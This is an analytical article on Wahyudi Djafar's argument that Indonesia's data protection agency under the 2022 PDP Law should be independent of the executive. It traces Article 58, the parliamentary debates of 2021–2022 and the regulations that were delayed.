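# Wahyudi Djafar on an independent data protection authority for Indonesia

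## Wahyudi Djafar and the law that created the agency

Wahyudi Djafar is an Indonesian human rights lawyer and privacy researcher. He argues that the body enforcing Law No. 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection (the PDP Law) must be independent of the executive, because ministries and other state institutions hold much of the personal data it must oversee. The law, enacted on 17 October 2022, was Indonesia's first general data protection law; earlier rules were spread across several regulations. It provides for an enforcement body, the PDP agency (Lembaga PDP or Badan PDP in Indonesian sources), but leaves almost every decision about the agency's form to the President.

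Djafar came to the subject through the Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM), an Indonesian human rights organisation. In *Data Regulation Legislation in Indonesia*, a talk for the Goethe-Institut's Digital Discourses series, Djafar explained how far the drafting of the law had got and which data protection concepts the drafters had considered. The profile printed with the talk describes Djafar as ELSAM's deputy director of research, working on privacy, freedom of expression and security sector reform. It also mentions many judicial review cases at the Constitutional Court, which tests statutes against the 1945 Constitution. Djafar later became ELSAM's executive director, but by March 2026 had left and was director of what VOI's *TNI's Involvement in Combating Terrorism with the Risk of Abuse of Authority* calls the "Rakhsa Institute". In that article, Djafar objected that phrases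 without clear limits, such as "other operations", in a draft presidential regulation on the armed forces' part in fighting terrorism make abuse possible. The worry about how much a President may settle by regulation also arises in data protection.

### What a supervisory authority does

A supervisory authority is a public body that monitors compliance with data protection law, handles complaints and imposes penalties. Data protection laws usually create one because the people they protect would struggle to enforce them on their own. According to the official elucidation (the explanatory notes that accompany an Indonesian statute), included in the law firm ABNR's bilingual edition, *Law Number 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection* (2022), information technology makes it very easy to collect a person's data and pass them on without that person's knowledge. People cannot sue over a misuse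 they do not know about, and those who do know will often have lost too little to justify a court case, even when the same misuse has affected millions of others. An authority can inspect without waiting for a victim to come forward, and one order from it can correct a practice for everybody.

Criminal courts enforce part of the PDP Law, but only after the harm has occurred. Four Indonesians who challenged the law before the Constitutional Court in April 2026 made this argument, and the court's decision, Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Putusan Nomor 153/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026), reproduces it. They cited two 2024 judgments of the Tangerang District Court. In one, the court sentenced a man who had traded about 10,000 population records to a year and nine months in prison under the PDP Law. The other concerned a sales supervisor who had used illegally obtained records to register SIM cards in bulk and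 meet a company target. Both prosecutions went ahead without a PDP agency, which weakens the petitioners' broader claim that the entire law had become impossible to execute. Only the law's administrative functions (routine supervision, complaints, orders and fines) cannot run without an agency.

The petitioners also compared Indonesia with the European Union, where every member state must have an independent supervisory authority, and with Singapore, Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Even the United States, which has no single data protection statute, relies on its Federal Trade Commission for enforcement. The petitioners' exhibits for Japan, South Korea and Canada were print-outs of Wikipedia entries, which are enough to show that such bodies are common but not how independent each one is in practice.

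The agency's independence is an issue in Indonesia because the PDP Law applies to public bodies. A controller decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Under Article 1, either can be a public body, a term that covers the executive, the legislature, the judiciary and other state institutions funded by national or regional budgets. The petitioners' list of reported leaks includes about 279 million records from the public health insurer BPJS Kesehatan in 2021 and about 204 million from the election commission in 2023. These figures come from press cuttings and press releases, several of which describe only suspected leaks, but they give a fair idea of how much data the state holds.

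### Article 58

The PDP agency's legal basis is a single article of five short paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 gives "the Government" a role in bringing about data protection under the law. Article 1 defines the Government as the President of the Republic, so the chapter on institutions begins with the President's role and mentions an agency only later.

Under paragraph 2, a *lembaga* (an institution or agency) carries out this work. The article does not name it, and the definitions in Article 1 do not include it. People have since called it "Lembaga PDP".

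Under paragraph 3, the President *menetapkan* the agency. ABNR translates the verb as "established", but "designates" or "determines" is closer. The difference matters because establishing an agency means creating a new one, whereas a President could in principle designate an existing body. The paragraph does not use *membentuk*, the ordinary Indonesian verb for forming an institution. The 2026 petitioners did use it when they asked the court to read into Article 58 a requirement that the agency be "formed and regulated". Readers would naturally expect a new body from the current text, but it does not explicitly require one, which is one reason the communications ministry's role in enforcement could remain in dispute.

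Paragraph 4 of Article 58 makes the agency answerable to the President. Johnny Plate, then communications minister, described the agency as both "under the President" and answerable to the President, and explained both by Indonesia's presidential system, according to *Menkominfo Lembaga Perlindungan Data Pribadi ada di bawah Presiden*, a report by the state news agency Antara. Article 58 does not say that the agency is under the President. A body can be required to report to a head of state without being in that person's chain of command, and whether this agency is in the President's depends on rules that Article 58 does not contain.

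Paragraph 5 leaves those rules, and all further rules about the agency, to a presidential regulation. Articles 58 to 61 do not specify how many people lead the agency, who chooses them, how long they serve, on what grounds the President may dismiss them or where its money comes from. None of the four articles contains the word "independent". The 2026 petitioners nonetheless told the court that the PDP Law expressly mandates an independent authority, citing Article 58(2), which contains no such mandate. One can argue that the agency *ought* to be independent, as Djafar does, or that it cannot do its job otherwise, but Article 58 does not make it so.

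### The powers in Articles 59 to 61

The articles on the agency's work are more detailed than Article 58. Article 59 gives the agency four functions: setting data protection policy and strategy, supervising how others carry out the law, enforcing the law by administrative means, and helping parties settle disputes out of court through methods such as mediation and arbitration. Article 60 lists fifteen powers.

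Rule-making is the first power on that list. The agency formulates and adopts data protection policy and, according to the elucidation, involves business organisations in the process. The elucidation makes no similar provision for civil society groups, which have to rely on a general article about public participation.

As a supervisor, the agency monitors whether controllers comply and assesses whether transfers of data abroad meet the legal conditions. It issues orders to controllers and processors based on its findings, and publishes the results of its supervision.

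Investigation takes up the most space. The agency receives and follows up complaints and reports. It can summon people, call experts, and demand information and documents. It can also examine electronic systems and premises, access the data, and appoint a third party for this work. The powers to summon and to demand documents explicitly extend to any "public body" connected with a suspected breach. To do its job, a PDP agency would at some point have to summon a ministry and ask to see its files.

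The sanctions in Article 57 are a written warning, a temporary halt to processing, the erasure or destruction of data, and an administrative fine of up to two per cent of annual income or annual receipts. The agency imposes them, and the article names no other body that could. It is unclear how the fine would apply to a public body, because the elucidation defines income in the language of company accounts, as a gross inflow of economic benefits that increases an entity's equity, other than through investors' contributions. "Annual receipts" may cover a ministry, however. The other three sanctions don't raise this problem, and an order to stop processing could hurt a government department more than a fine paid from one public account into another.

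The agency's remaining powers are to assist the police and prosecutors with data crimes, work with foreign authorities on cross-border breaches, and ask the prosecution service for legal help in disputes.

Article 61 requires a government regulation to set out the procedure for using all fifteen powers. For instance, Article 60 lets the agency summon a witness, but the regulation is meant to supply the missing rules on notice and on what happens if the witness fails to appear.

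### The two regulations

The PDP Law therefore depends on two further instruments. News reports often refer to both as "the implementing rules" without distinguishing them, or treat the arrival of one as progress on the other.

Article 61 calls for a government regulation (*peraturan pemerintah*) on the agency's procedures, and other articles call for one on data protection officers, transfers abroad and the process for imposing sanctions. The government issued the implementing regulation as Government Regulation No. 33 of 2026.

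Article 58(5) requires a presidential regulation (*peraturan presiden*) to set up the PDP agency and fix its structure. The implementing regulation cannot take its place, however detailed its rules on complaint forms or fines, because it sets procedure for the agency but does not create it. Having the presidential regulation without the implementing regulation would be less serious but still awkward, since the new agency would hold the Article 60 powers without the procedure that Article 61 requires for their use.

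The two kinds of regulation also differ in rank. The petitioners of 2026 explained to the Mahkamah Konstitusi that a government regulation carries out a statute and ranks directly below it, while a presidential regulation ranks one step lower and may also carry out a government regulation. The President issues both. The presidential regulation matters more to Djafar's argument because every safeguard that Article 58 omits (appointment, tenure, dismissal, budget) has to go into it, which means the President writes those safeguards and a later President can change them.

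Even people who study the law closely mix the two up. The petitioners set out the distinction in a table, but some pages earlier they treated the missing *presidential* regulation as the instrument that should carry out both Article 58(5) and Article 61. Their formal requests were similarly confused. They asked the court to declare both articles conditionally unconstitutional but supplied new wording only for Article 58(5), then asked for the same declaration on Article 61 again in the next request. The court found the requests unclear and therefore declared the petition inadmissible on 17 June 2026.

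### What fell due in October 2024

The PDP Law took effect when the government promulgated it in October 2022, with a two-year transitional period for compliance. That period ended on 17 October 2024, which many Indonesian commentators have also treated as the deadline for creating the PDP agency.

A month before 17 October 2024, Pratama Persadha, a cybersecurity specialist, said in Antara (2024) that the President had until that date to form the agency, because the law dated from 17 October 2022. The same article gives reason to doubt this, since it describes the two years as time for controllers, processors and others involved in data processing to adjust. That is what Article 74, the transitional provision, lays down, and it does not cover the President's duty to designate an agency. The Antara article also wrongly says the law entered into force only in October 2024, which makes 17 October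 look more like a general starting date than it was.

The petitioners of 2026 took the opposite view, complaining that Articles 58(5) and 61 are "open-ended", with no time limit for the agency or for either regulation. They asked the Constitutional Court to add a limit of two years from the date of its judgment. They cited as precedent the court's Decision No. 121/PUU-XXII/2024 on the civil service, which required an independent body to oversee merit-based appointments and gave the state two years to form it. It is a little odd that they asked only for a deadline, and not also for the agency to be independent.

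The petitioners have the better reading on the deadline. Neither Article 58 nor Article 61 contains a date, and Article 74 addresses those who process data. This conclusion rests on the wording alone, because the court never ruled on the merits.

Pratama's reading makes practical sense. Article 46 requires a controller that suffers a breach to notify the people affected and the agency in writing within three days, and only the agency can impose the sanctions in Article 57. A government that wanted the law to work from October 2024 therefore needed an agency in place by then. This is a good reason to criticise the delay, but it does not make the date a legal deadline for the President.

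The compliance deadline did apply to the state's own handling of personal data. Public bodies are controllers and processors under the law, just as companies are, so ministries had to comply by 17 October 2024 even if the President had not yet designated an agency to supervise them.

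## The case for a separate authority, 2019 to early 2022

In May 2019, The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that Indonesia's communications ministry had finished its draft bill and that the government would raise its plan for an independent data protection commission in talks with the House of Representatives (DPR). Djafar, then a researcher at ELSAM, warned that this could prolong the talks because the House might not share the government's view, and pointed to the Philippines, which had an independent regulator. Djafar was right about the delay, but the House held out for independence and the government opposed it. Article 58 of the government's bill, which an official read out at a committee meeting minuted by DPR RI (2024), gave the role to "the minister".

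In the same year, Djafar and M. Jodi Santoso published a 29-page ELSAM paper, *Perlindungan Data Pribadi: Pentingnya Otoritas Pengawasan Independen* ("Personal data protection: the importance of an independent supervisory authority"). Doly (2021), of parliament's research service, discusses the paper in *Pembentukan Lembaga Pengawas Pelindungan Data Pribadi dalam Perspektif Pembentukan Lembaga Negara Baru*. Doly describes it as arguing for an independent authority by comparing models and foreign practice, discussing independence, and then sketching the authority's position, structure, functions and powers.

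Doly also says that the paper does not examine the authority's institutional form, which is hard to reconcile with that list. The complaint seems to be about constitutional theory, meaning what kind of state organ the authority would be. Doly proposes an independent auxiliary organ (one that stands beside the main branches of government), created by a statute that also sets out its functions and powers. This goes further than Article 58 of the enacted law, which leaves the agency's structure to the President.

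### Leaks that nobody accounted for

Djafar made a more practical argument on 29 July 2021. That week, a lawmaker cited the leak of two million customers' data from the insurer BRI Life, according to VOI's *2 Million BRI Life Customer Data Leaked* (2021). VOI quoted Djafar as saying of earlier leaks, "We have never received a report that is accountable", by which he meant a report showing that somebody had resolved the case.

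A data protection authority would investigate leaks, using forensics where necessary. It would check whether a person suing over a leak was among the victims, give the court evidence of the loss, and file a claim for compensation. Djafar reasoned that the leaked data that caused the loss are "not necessarily" the plaintiff's, and that victims can hardly prove the connection themselves. Someone defrauded by telephone, for example, may have given the same number to a dozen companies. An investigator has to access the companies' systems to find out which one leaked it.

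This is a good argument for an authority with technical staff and powers of entry. It is a weaker argument for independence, since a ministry team with the same staff and powers could do the same forensic work. Djafar did not press the point that day, and said only that the House and the ministry should find common ground. The enacted law gave them part of what they described. The PDP agency may publish the results of its supervision, but none of its fifteen powers allows it to sue on a victim's behalf.

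A data protection authority's independence matters more when the leak comes from the state. On 13 October 2021 a seller using the name C77 offered two database files on RaidForums, a site where hackers traded stolen data. The files held complaints made to a state body, the Indonesian Child Protection Commission (KPAI). According to VOI's *Data At KPAI Is Tampered With* (2021), a sample of the data contained 13 kinds of personal data, including names, identity numbers, addresses, dates of birth and religion. A member of the commission confirmed the incident, and the National Cyber and Crypto Agency opened an investigation. Less than three months earlier, data had leaked from e-HAC, an app run by the health ministry.

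Djafar treated the commission like any other data controller, with at least six duties: to comply and be accountable for its compliance, secure its processing, keep records of it, preserve confidentiality, give notice of a breach, and assess the impact on data protection. Djafar said repeated leaks showed that the protection system and its enforcement were weak. Most of the statement was about children. The bill classed children's data as sensitive, so it could be processed only under conditions such as explicit consent, and Djafar asked how a child still in the care of a parent or guardian could give that consent.

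They did not mention the authority's independence in that statement, and e-HAC was a harder case for the ministry's plan. Officials at the communications ministry could probably have investigated the Child Protection Commission without much embarrassment, but with e-HAC they would have been investigating another minister's department.

Djafar made the connection the following month at a panel on independent authorities, which the listing *Ensuring effective implementation of Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law* (2021) advertised as drawing on experience in Europe, Brazil and Indonesia. The core of Djafar's case, reported in ANTARA's *Indonesia perlu UU Pelindungan Data Pribadi dengan pengawasan seimbang*, was that independence was important because the authority would supervise processing by public bodies or the government as well as by private companies.

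They added that an independent supervisor would help Indonesian law count as equivalent to the laws of other countries. Sukamta, a member of Commission I, the House committee handling the bill, had said in March that comparable protection was the main condition for transferring data between countries. Sukamta said the supervisory body would help determine whether Indonesia's law was comparable (Kustiasih, Harbowo and Purnamasari, 2021, *Data Protection Bill Crucial but Facing Deadlock*).

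### Why the ministry wanted the job

The minister, Johnny Plate, told Kustiasih and colleagues that the government's National Data Center should supervise data protection. The centre belonged to the communications ministry, and officials of the second-highest civil service grade ran it. Plate said that many countries had a similar arrangement.

Semuel Pangerapan, the ministry's director general for applications, gave fuller reasons to the House's working committee in April 2021. He said on 6 April that the ministry was already doing the work. Two of its directorates dealt with data protection, and it had sent an official to Malaysia when a problem arose there. It lacked only penalties. After the breach at the online marketplace Tokopedia, it could only send a written reprimand because no statute provided for a fine.

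Two days later, according to the minutes published as DPR RI's *Risalah Rapat Panitia Kerja RUU tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi (PDP)* (2024), Pangerapan addressed the concern about the state policing itself. He said the House could summon the executive at any time and the Ombudsman already oversaw public services. He also said one ministry would not be investigating another. Each ministry had a data centre, headed by an official no higher than director, that would act as its data protection officer. If health data leaked, investigators would ask that office who was responsible and why the leak had happened, and would not investigate the ministry as an institution. Pangerapan also argued that somebody had to answer for the law, and that the existing statute on electronic information and transactions already gave the government that role.

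The wording of the ministry's proposal changed between the two meetings. Under the text Pangerapan read out on 6 April, the government would supervise "professionally and independently". The 8 April version replaced "independently" with "accountably", and a later paragraph gave supervision to the minister.

### The conflict of interest

Sukamta replied that the government would be one of the largest data controllers under the law, with 34 ministries, other agencies, and perhaps hundreds of units managing data. He argued that if it also wrote the rules and supervised compliance, it would be too powerful and would face a conflict of interest. He reminded colleagues that they would not always be in government. Junico Siahaan, of the President's party, called the arrangement *jeruk makan jeruk* ("oranges eating oranges"), an idiom for dealing with one's own kind.

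Siahaan also argued against Plate's proposal on the grounds that the planned national data centre would hold the whole government's data under the communications ministry. The ministry would then be enforcing the law on the largest store of public data while running it. Christina Aryani of the Golkar party noted that ministers are politicians who represent parties, and thought it unwise just to hope that having an Ombudsman would prevent misuse of the data.

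Taufiq Abdullah, of the PKB party, argued that a supervisor inside a ministry might manage to deal with a fellow minister, but would hold back or avoid the matter altogether if an office close to the president, such as the State Secretariat or the Presidential Staff Office, broke the law.

Pangerapan's point about data centres does not really answer this. A data centre runs the systems, but a minister may have decided what data to collect and whom to share it with, and under the PDP Law the body that makes those decisions is the controller. Investigators who look only at the technical office can find a badly configured server, but they can't easily establish that the ministry should never have built the database.

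Bobby Rizaldi, also of Golkar, told the committee that Malaysia and Singapore put their authorities under the government, but that their laws bound only private organisations. The Indonesian bill also covered the state. A ministry that supervises only private organisations does not have the conflict of interest that comes with supervising the state, so the two countries' example supports ministerial supervision only of private organisations.

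The ministry's best argument was its experience. Yan Mandenas of the Gerindra party said the many unresolved breaches proved that the government could not handle them, while Pangerapan blamed the lack of penalties. The record Djafar complained of in July fits either explanation, because the ministry had not yet had the power to fine.

### Parliament's design

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who appeared with Djafar on the November panel, listed five conditions for an authority's independence, based on Article 52 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The conditions were freedom from outside influence, avoidance of conflicts of interest, adequate resources, competent people, and control over the authority's own funds.

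On 8 April Abdul Kharis Almasyhari, who chaired the committee, had already read out the House's own draft legal text for a "Personal Data Protection Authority" with nine or eleven members. A selection committee formed by the government would propose three candidates for each seat, the House would choose among them after public hearings, and the President would appoint those chosen. Members would serve five-year terms, renewable once. The President could dismiss them only with the House's approval, on grounds that included a serious criminal conviction, membership of a political party and a breach of the authority's code of ethics.

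The authority would report regularly to both the President and the House. It could act on its own initiative, inspect a controller's offices and equipment without notice, issue decisions, and impose administrative sanctions on government and companies. Its funding would come from the state budget or other lawful sources. The draft also required the state to set up the authority within two years of the law's promulgation. Article 58 has no such time limit, and the 2026 petitioners asked the Constitutional Court to add one.

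By Leufer's measure, the draft did well on appointments and conflicts of interest but poorly on funding, because it named the source of the funds without giving the authority control over them. Its other weaknesses included making "low performance" a ground for dismissal and leaving the authority's organisation, functions and powers to a presidential decision. One clause described the authority as free of the government's influence, but the next made it answerable to the President. The drafters had worked in a hurry, and Kharis admitted that somebody had pasted in another ground for dismissal, which concerned owning a broadcaster.

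Sukamta wanted a second body to supervise the authority, with both answering to the President and the House. His proposal at least addressed Pangerapan's question about who would be responsible.

The committee could not set Article 58 aside, as Pangerapan had suggested, because too many other articles referred to the supervisory body. On 1 July 2021 Kharis announced that the talks had broken down. *Pemerintah Dinilai Tak Konsisten, RUU PDP Terancam 'Deadlock'* (Rosyid, 2021) reports that he accused the government's team of first accepting a body that answered directly to the President and then proposing one under the ministry again. This is the House's account, and the April minutes record no such agreement. If there was one, the two sides must have reached it in the following weeks. The committee had discussed 143 of the bill's 371 items, and most of the other 228 concerned the supervisory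 body. According to VOI's *Responding To Jokowi's Order To Immediately Complete The PDP Bill* (2021), the bill was still unfinished in December and had moved to the list of priorities for 2022.

### Persadha's commission

In April 2022, the cybersecurity specialist Pratama Persadha proposed a PDP Commission, an independent state commission equal in rank to the others. Persadha argued in TheIndonesia.id (2022) that the law would have to restrain large organisations, including state institutions, and that a body under the communications ministry or the cyber agency would be too weak to stand up to senior officials. Persadha conceded that some countries put the body under a ministry, but said that their political and economic conditions differed from Indonesia's.

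Djafar and Persadha agree on the main point, that a body supervising the state should be outside the ministries. Both also make international arguments, Djafar about legal equivalence and Persadha about reassuring investors.

Persadha was more specific about membership, proposing that the government and the House nominate commissioners to represent civil servants, the community, academics, professionals and officials. Its plan for choosing members is closer to the House's draft than to Djafar's statements of July and November 2021, which did not cover the question. The seats for civil servants and officials are also hard to reconcile with Djafar's reasoning, because they would give people from the supervised institutions a vote on how those institutions are supervised.

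## The objection to an agency under the President, September 2022

### The settlement of 7 September

On 6 July 2022, Meutya Hafid, who chaired Commission I, announced that the House and the government had overcome their sharp differences and that only drafting and checking remained. IndonesiaSatu's *RUU PDP Segera Disahkan* (2022), which reported the announcement, still described the agency as independent, although the President would be in charge of forming it. Two months later, the leading negotiators on both sides were avoiding the word "independent".

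The commission and the government unanimously endorsed the bill on 7 September. According to *President to control new data protection agency* (Janti, 2022), they agreed to define the agency's role in general terms, make it answer to the President, and leave its institutional design to the President. Abdul Kharis Almasyhari, the commission's deputy chairman, said lawmakers had not wanted the agency under the ministry. He would not call it independent because the bill did not contain the word. Johnny Plate, the communications minister, also asked reporters not to use the word because "the terminology is not clear", and said the agency would be within the executive branch.

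Kharis only described the text, while Plate said where the agency would sit. Article 58 leaves that open, but Plate spoke for the government, which would write the presidential regulation.

The House got a body that would report directly to the President, an arrangement Kharis had accused the government of abandoning in July 2021. In exchange, it gave up most of its 2021 draft, including its say over the members and the clause on freedom from the government's influence. According to minutes published by DPR RI, Taufiq Abdullah had told the committee in April 2021 that the dispute was over the body's status and degree of independence, not its functions. The September 2022 text listed the functions but left the President to decide the status.

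The deal came during a run of leaks. Suhenda and Janti (2022), in *Indonesia passes long-awaited privacy bill*, counted at least five in August alone, including one involving customers of the state electricity company PLN. In September somebody reportedly stole data on more than a billion registered SIM cards, and the communications ministry denied being the source. Then a hacker using the name Bjorka claimed to be selling 679,180 documents, including letters to and from the President. If the ministry had won the argument over supervision, its own officials would have had to check its denial about the SIM cards. An agency outside the ministry avoids that problem, but the Bjorka case would have led its investigators to the President's own correspondence.

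### Djafar's objection

On 8 September, the day after the deal, Djafar told Janti that the bill was "good enough" but not comprehensive, and that the agency should be the key to putting it into practice. They worried that the government would keep the agency under tight control.

Djafar's argument starts from the agency's duty to police public bodies. Nobody disputed this duty, and Articles 2 and 19 of the agreed text, DPR RI's *Rancangan Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2022), make it clear. He asked how an agency within the executive, under the President, could investigate and penalise government institutions. Plate himself had described the agency this way, but Article 58 does not require it, so this part of the objection applies to the agency Plate described and not to every agency the article would allow.

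Djafar then asked whether an agency at the same level as a ministry could penalise other ministries. Legally it could, because its power to impose sanctions does not depend on rank. In practice, though, a minister can ignore an order from an equal until the President, who is senior to both, intervenes.

Finally, Djafar pointed out that the bill did not state how much autonomy the agency would have, and concluded that the agency's strength and effectiveness would depend on the President's political will.

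This conclusion is more modest than the fear of impunity that led the newspaper's report, and easier to defend. It follows from the missing safeguards alone. If the President writes all the rules on appointment, tenure and funding, the President decides how strong the agency is, wherever it sits in government. The questions about rank and the executive explain why a President might prefer a weak agency. Djafar did not claim that an agency answerable to a President must fail.

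A year later, Nugroho and Syarief (2023) reached much the same view in *What Can We Expect of Indonesia's PDP Law?*, written for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore. They thought an agency equal in rank to the bodies it regulates could do little to establish which ministry was responsible for a leak of civil registry data, and that its reach would depend heavily on the President's "good will". They also read Article 58 as requiring a ministerial-level body, but it does not require one. Their list of institutions responsible for setting up the agency includes the State Secretariat and the Presidential Staff Office, the two offices Abdullah had warned about in 2021.

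In *Urgensi Pembentukan Lembaga Pengawas Data Pribadi sebagai Upaya Pelindungan Hukum*, Ayiliani and Farida (2024) started from the issue of data transfers abroad and recommended an independent regulatory agency to limit other authorities' interference in supervision and enforcement.

The government could cite its own record of handling data protection violations. When the House passed the bill on 20 September, Plate read out a statement, Presiden Republik Indonesia's *Pendapat Akhir Presiden atas Rancangan Undang-Undang tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2022). According to it, officials had handled 67 reported violations since 2019, 41 involving private organisations and 26 involving public ones. They had completed 33 cases with "sanctions and/or recommendations", nine against public controllers and 24 against private ones.

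So part of the executive had already reached findings against public bodies, which counts against the strongest version of Djafar's worry. How much is unclear, because the figures combine sanctions with recommendations, which may have no consequences for a ministry. About 35 per cent of the public cases ended in one or the other, compared with 59 per cent of the private cases. The gap may not reflect leniency toward public bodies, since the statement does not break down by sector the 19 reports that turned out not to be violations or the 15 still open. Plate also referred in the same speech to "the government as supervisor", much as the ministry had before the compromise.

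### Penalties for public authorities

Djafar separately criticised the bill's penalties. It clearly provided for prison or fines for individuals and companies that a court found guilty, they said, but did not set out how to punish a public authority responsible for a breach. After the law passed, they told Suhenda and Janti that a fine of two per cent makes sense for a company because it comes out of annual earnings. The logical equivalent for a state institution would be a two per cent budget cut, but the rules did not provide for one. Djafar also doubted that suspending a state controller's operations was wise, since public services could stop.

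The enacted text supports Djafar on criminal penalties. The offences apply to "every person" (*setiap orang*), which Article 1 defines as an individual or a corporation. The article defines public bodies separately, so a ministry appears to fall outside the criminal provisions, although an official who sells its records can still go to prison as an individual.

Djafar's complaint about administrative penalties is too broad, because ministries are liable to the sanctions in Article 57 like any other controller. The fine is harder to apply to them. Even if "annual receipts" covers a ministry, a fine on receipts is not a budget cut, and the detailed rules on fines came only in 2026.

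### A hypothetical leak

In a hypothetical case, a ministry pays a housing subsidy and keeps a register of two million applicants, with their identity numbers, incomes and family details. A contractor copies the register to an unprotected server, and within a week somebody is selling the data on a hacking forum.

The ministry has three days to notify the applicants and the agency, but it denies the leak instead. A similar case occurred in November 2022, when, according to Nugroho and Syarief, the health ministry failed to tell the public about a leak and the minister's firm denial stopped further investigation within the ministry. An outside agency is useful here because it can act on a complaint from an applicant who recognises the stolen record as their own. The applicant may have few other options, because Article 15 limits several rights, including the right to have data erased, where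 the public interest in running the state is at stake.

The head of the agency decides whether to take up the complaint. If the President appointed the head without an open selection and can dismiss them at any time, and the minister belongs to a party whose support the President needs, the head has a good reason to leave the complaint in the queue, even if nobody orders them to.

If the head goes ahead anyway, investigators ask for the contract, the processing records required by Article 31 and the impact assessment that Article 34 requires for large-scale processing. They also have to examine the server, which takes forensic staff and money. An agency that gets its budget through another ministry may run out of money, and investigators on loan from ministries may not want to make enemies in the departments they will return to. Article 60 allows the agency to appoint a third party to examine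 the server, but somebody still has to pay for the examination.

The ministry could then refuse to hand over its files. The agency can summon officials and demand documents, but Article 60 does not itself set a penalty for refusing. According to minutes published by DPR RI, the House's 2021 draft would have let the authority ask criminal investigators to bring in people who ignored a summons. Without that power, the rank of the agency's head matters a great deal. A junior head can write to the ministry again, while one with a minister's rank can take the dispute to the President, who may side with the ministry.

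If the agency gets the files, it may find that the ministry never checked on its contractor, which breaches Article 37. It then orders the ministry to remove the exposed copy, warn the applicants and secure the register. The minister can delay complying, and the agency again has to rely on the President's support or impose a sanction.

It is hard to find a suitable sanction. A halt to processing would stop the subsidy payments, and erasing the register would hurt the applicants more than the ministry. Suppose the ministry has a budget of 10 trillion rupiah and collects 50 billion rupiah a year in fees. If "annual receipts" means the fees, the maximum fine is 1 billion rupiah. Djafar's two per cent budget cut would take 200 billion. The remaining sanction is a written warning, which the agency can make more effective by publishing its findings. Publication may be its most effective measure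 against a ministry, but a head who can be dismissed overnight would hesitate to use it.

### The replies

In ANTARA's *Menkominfo*, Plate defended placing the agency under the President by pointing to Indonesia's presidential system. This is a serious argument, because the agency makes policy, enters premises and imposes fines, and voters in a presidential system hold one elected person responsible for how the executive uses such powers. A body that answered to nobody could abuse them. The argument supports requiring reports, audits and explanations of decisions, but it does not show that the President needs to be able to steer a particular investigation or remove the agency's head for pursuing it. Plate was also right that "independent" is vague, but the drafters could have defined it.

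Rizki Natakusumah, a member of Commission I, replied to the critics that all controllers and processors, public and private, must comply with the law, and later said that its sanctions would apply to state controllers too. He told Janti that an entity under a ministry might have too broad an authority. He said the President could decide where the agency belonged and would understand that public institutions have breaches as well. The law's text supports him on who must comply. His point is also strengthened by the fact that a presidential regulation ranks below a statute, so it cannot exempt ministries or take away the agency's powers. But it can leave the agency with a head and a budget that make those powers hard to use. Natakusumah was relying on the President's understanding to avoid that, and Djafar's complaint was that everybody would have to rely on it.

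The best answer to the problem of rank came from Irine Yusiana Roba of the President's party in July 2021, more than a year before the deal. Roba asked whether a director general in the communications ministry would dare to investigate a minister suspected of leaking citizens' data (Rosyid, 2021, *Otoritas Independen Syarat Mutlak Lindungi Data Pribadi Warga*). An independent body answering directly to the President would be freer to investigate both senior officials and company directors. It would have no minister above it, and if a minister obstructed an inquiry, it could go directly to the President, whom every minister has to obey.

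This works well for an ordinary ministry and a President who wants the law to succeed, but badly when the leak is in the President's own office. Roba had also asked for both independence and a direct line to the President, and the September deal guaranteed only the direct line. Roba thought independence would help abroad too, because European authorities would not join investigations with an Indonesian body that lacked it, and Japan and South Korea had revised their laws so that the European Union would treat them as equivalent. For Roba, this outweighed the government's wish to limit the number of state institutions.

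Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, took up the question at its national conference in February 2025. In its recommendations, *Mempercepat Pembentukan Lembaga Perlindungan Data Pribadi*, it accepts that the President forms the agency and that the agency answers to the President. It opposes making the agency subordinate to the executive or to a ministry, because the law binds public institutions and many of the leaks have come from government bodies. This reasoning is close to Djafar's, but Nahdlatul Ulama treats accountability to the President as compatible with the agency's independence.

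The recommendations also allow for transforming an existing body, such as the National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN), instead of creating a new one. That would save time and might bring in technical staff, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand for independence unless it changed who controls the body as well as its powers. Nugroho and Syarief write that BSSN and the communications ministry shifted the blame onto each other during the Bjorka affair. A successor to BSSN could have to judge failures its own staff contributed to.

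### What a presidential regulation could supply

The President could meet much of Djafar's objection without going back to the House. The presidential regulation could provide for an open selection, exclude party members, set fixed terms and limit dismissal to a short list of grounds. It could give the head a minister's rank and the agency its own secretariat and investigators. It could also forbid any official, including the President's staff, to give instructions in an individual case. Article 58 would allow this, since the agency could still answer to the President through regular public reports. Funding is harder to secure by regulation because the President can propose a separate budget for the agency, but the House has to approve the state budget each year.

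Even with all these safeguards, a President who found the agency troublesome could amend the regulation and then dismiss its head under the new rules. Only a statute, which the President cannot change alone, can prevent this. The House would also need to amend the PDP Law to give itself a binding vote on appointments and dismissals, or to make the agency answerable to anyone besides the President.

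Replacing the fine with a budget cut for public bodies would also take an amendment, because Article 57 fixes the basis for the fine. So would making a ministry criminally liable. The Constitutional Court could read a requirement of independence into Article 58, as it did for the body overseeing the civil service. But unless the court went into much more detail, the President would still decide the agency's budget, its members' terms and the grounds for dismissing them.

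## The missed deadline and the unfinished agency, October 2024 to December 2026

On 25 November 2022, less than six weeks after the PDP Law took effect, Djafar argued in The Jakarta Post's *Data breaches abound as government drags feet on new privacy law* (2022) that the state should put the law into practice before the transitional period ended, if only to let data processors adjust their systems. Djafar said that processors would need technical guidelines during those two years, and that this required the agency and the implementing regulations.

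This point was about sequence and would apply even to an agency with no independence. A hospital that must comply by a certain date has to know beforehand what compliance involves. When Djafar spoke, the communications ministry was only starting work on the presidential regulation and had not yet published a draft of the implementing regulation. The two years ended with neither regulation in place.

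Djafar does not appear to have commented publicly on the missed deadline itself. The criticism in The Jakarta Post's *Govt moving at snail's pace in forming data protection body* (17 October 2024) came from Pratama Persadha, who called the government "half-hearted" because it had not even produced a presidential regulation.

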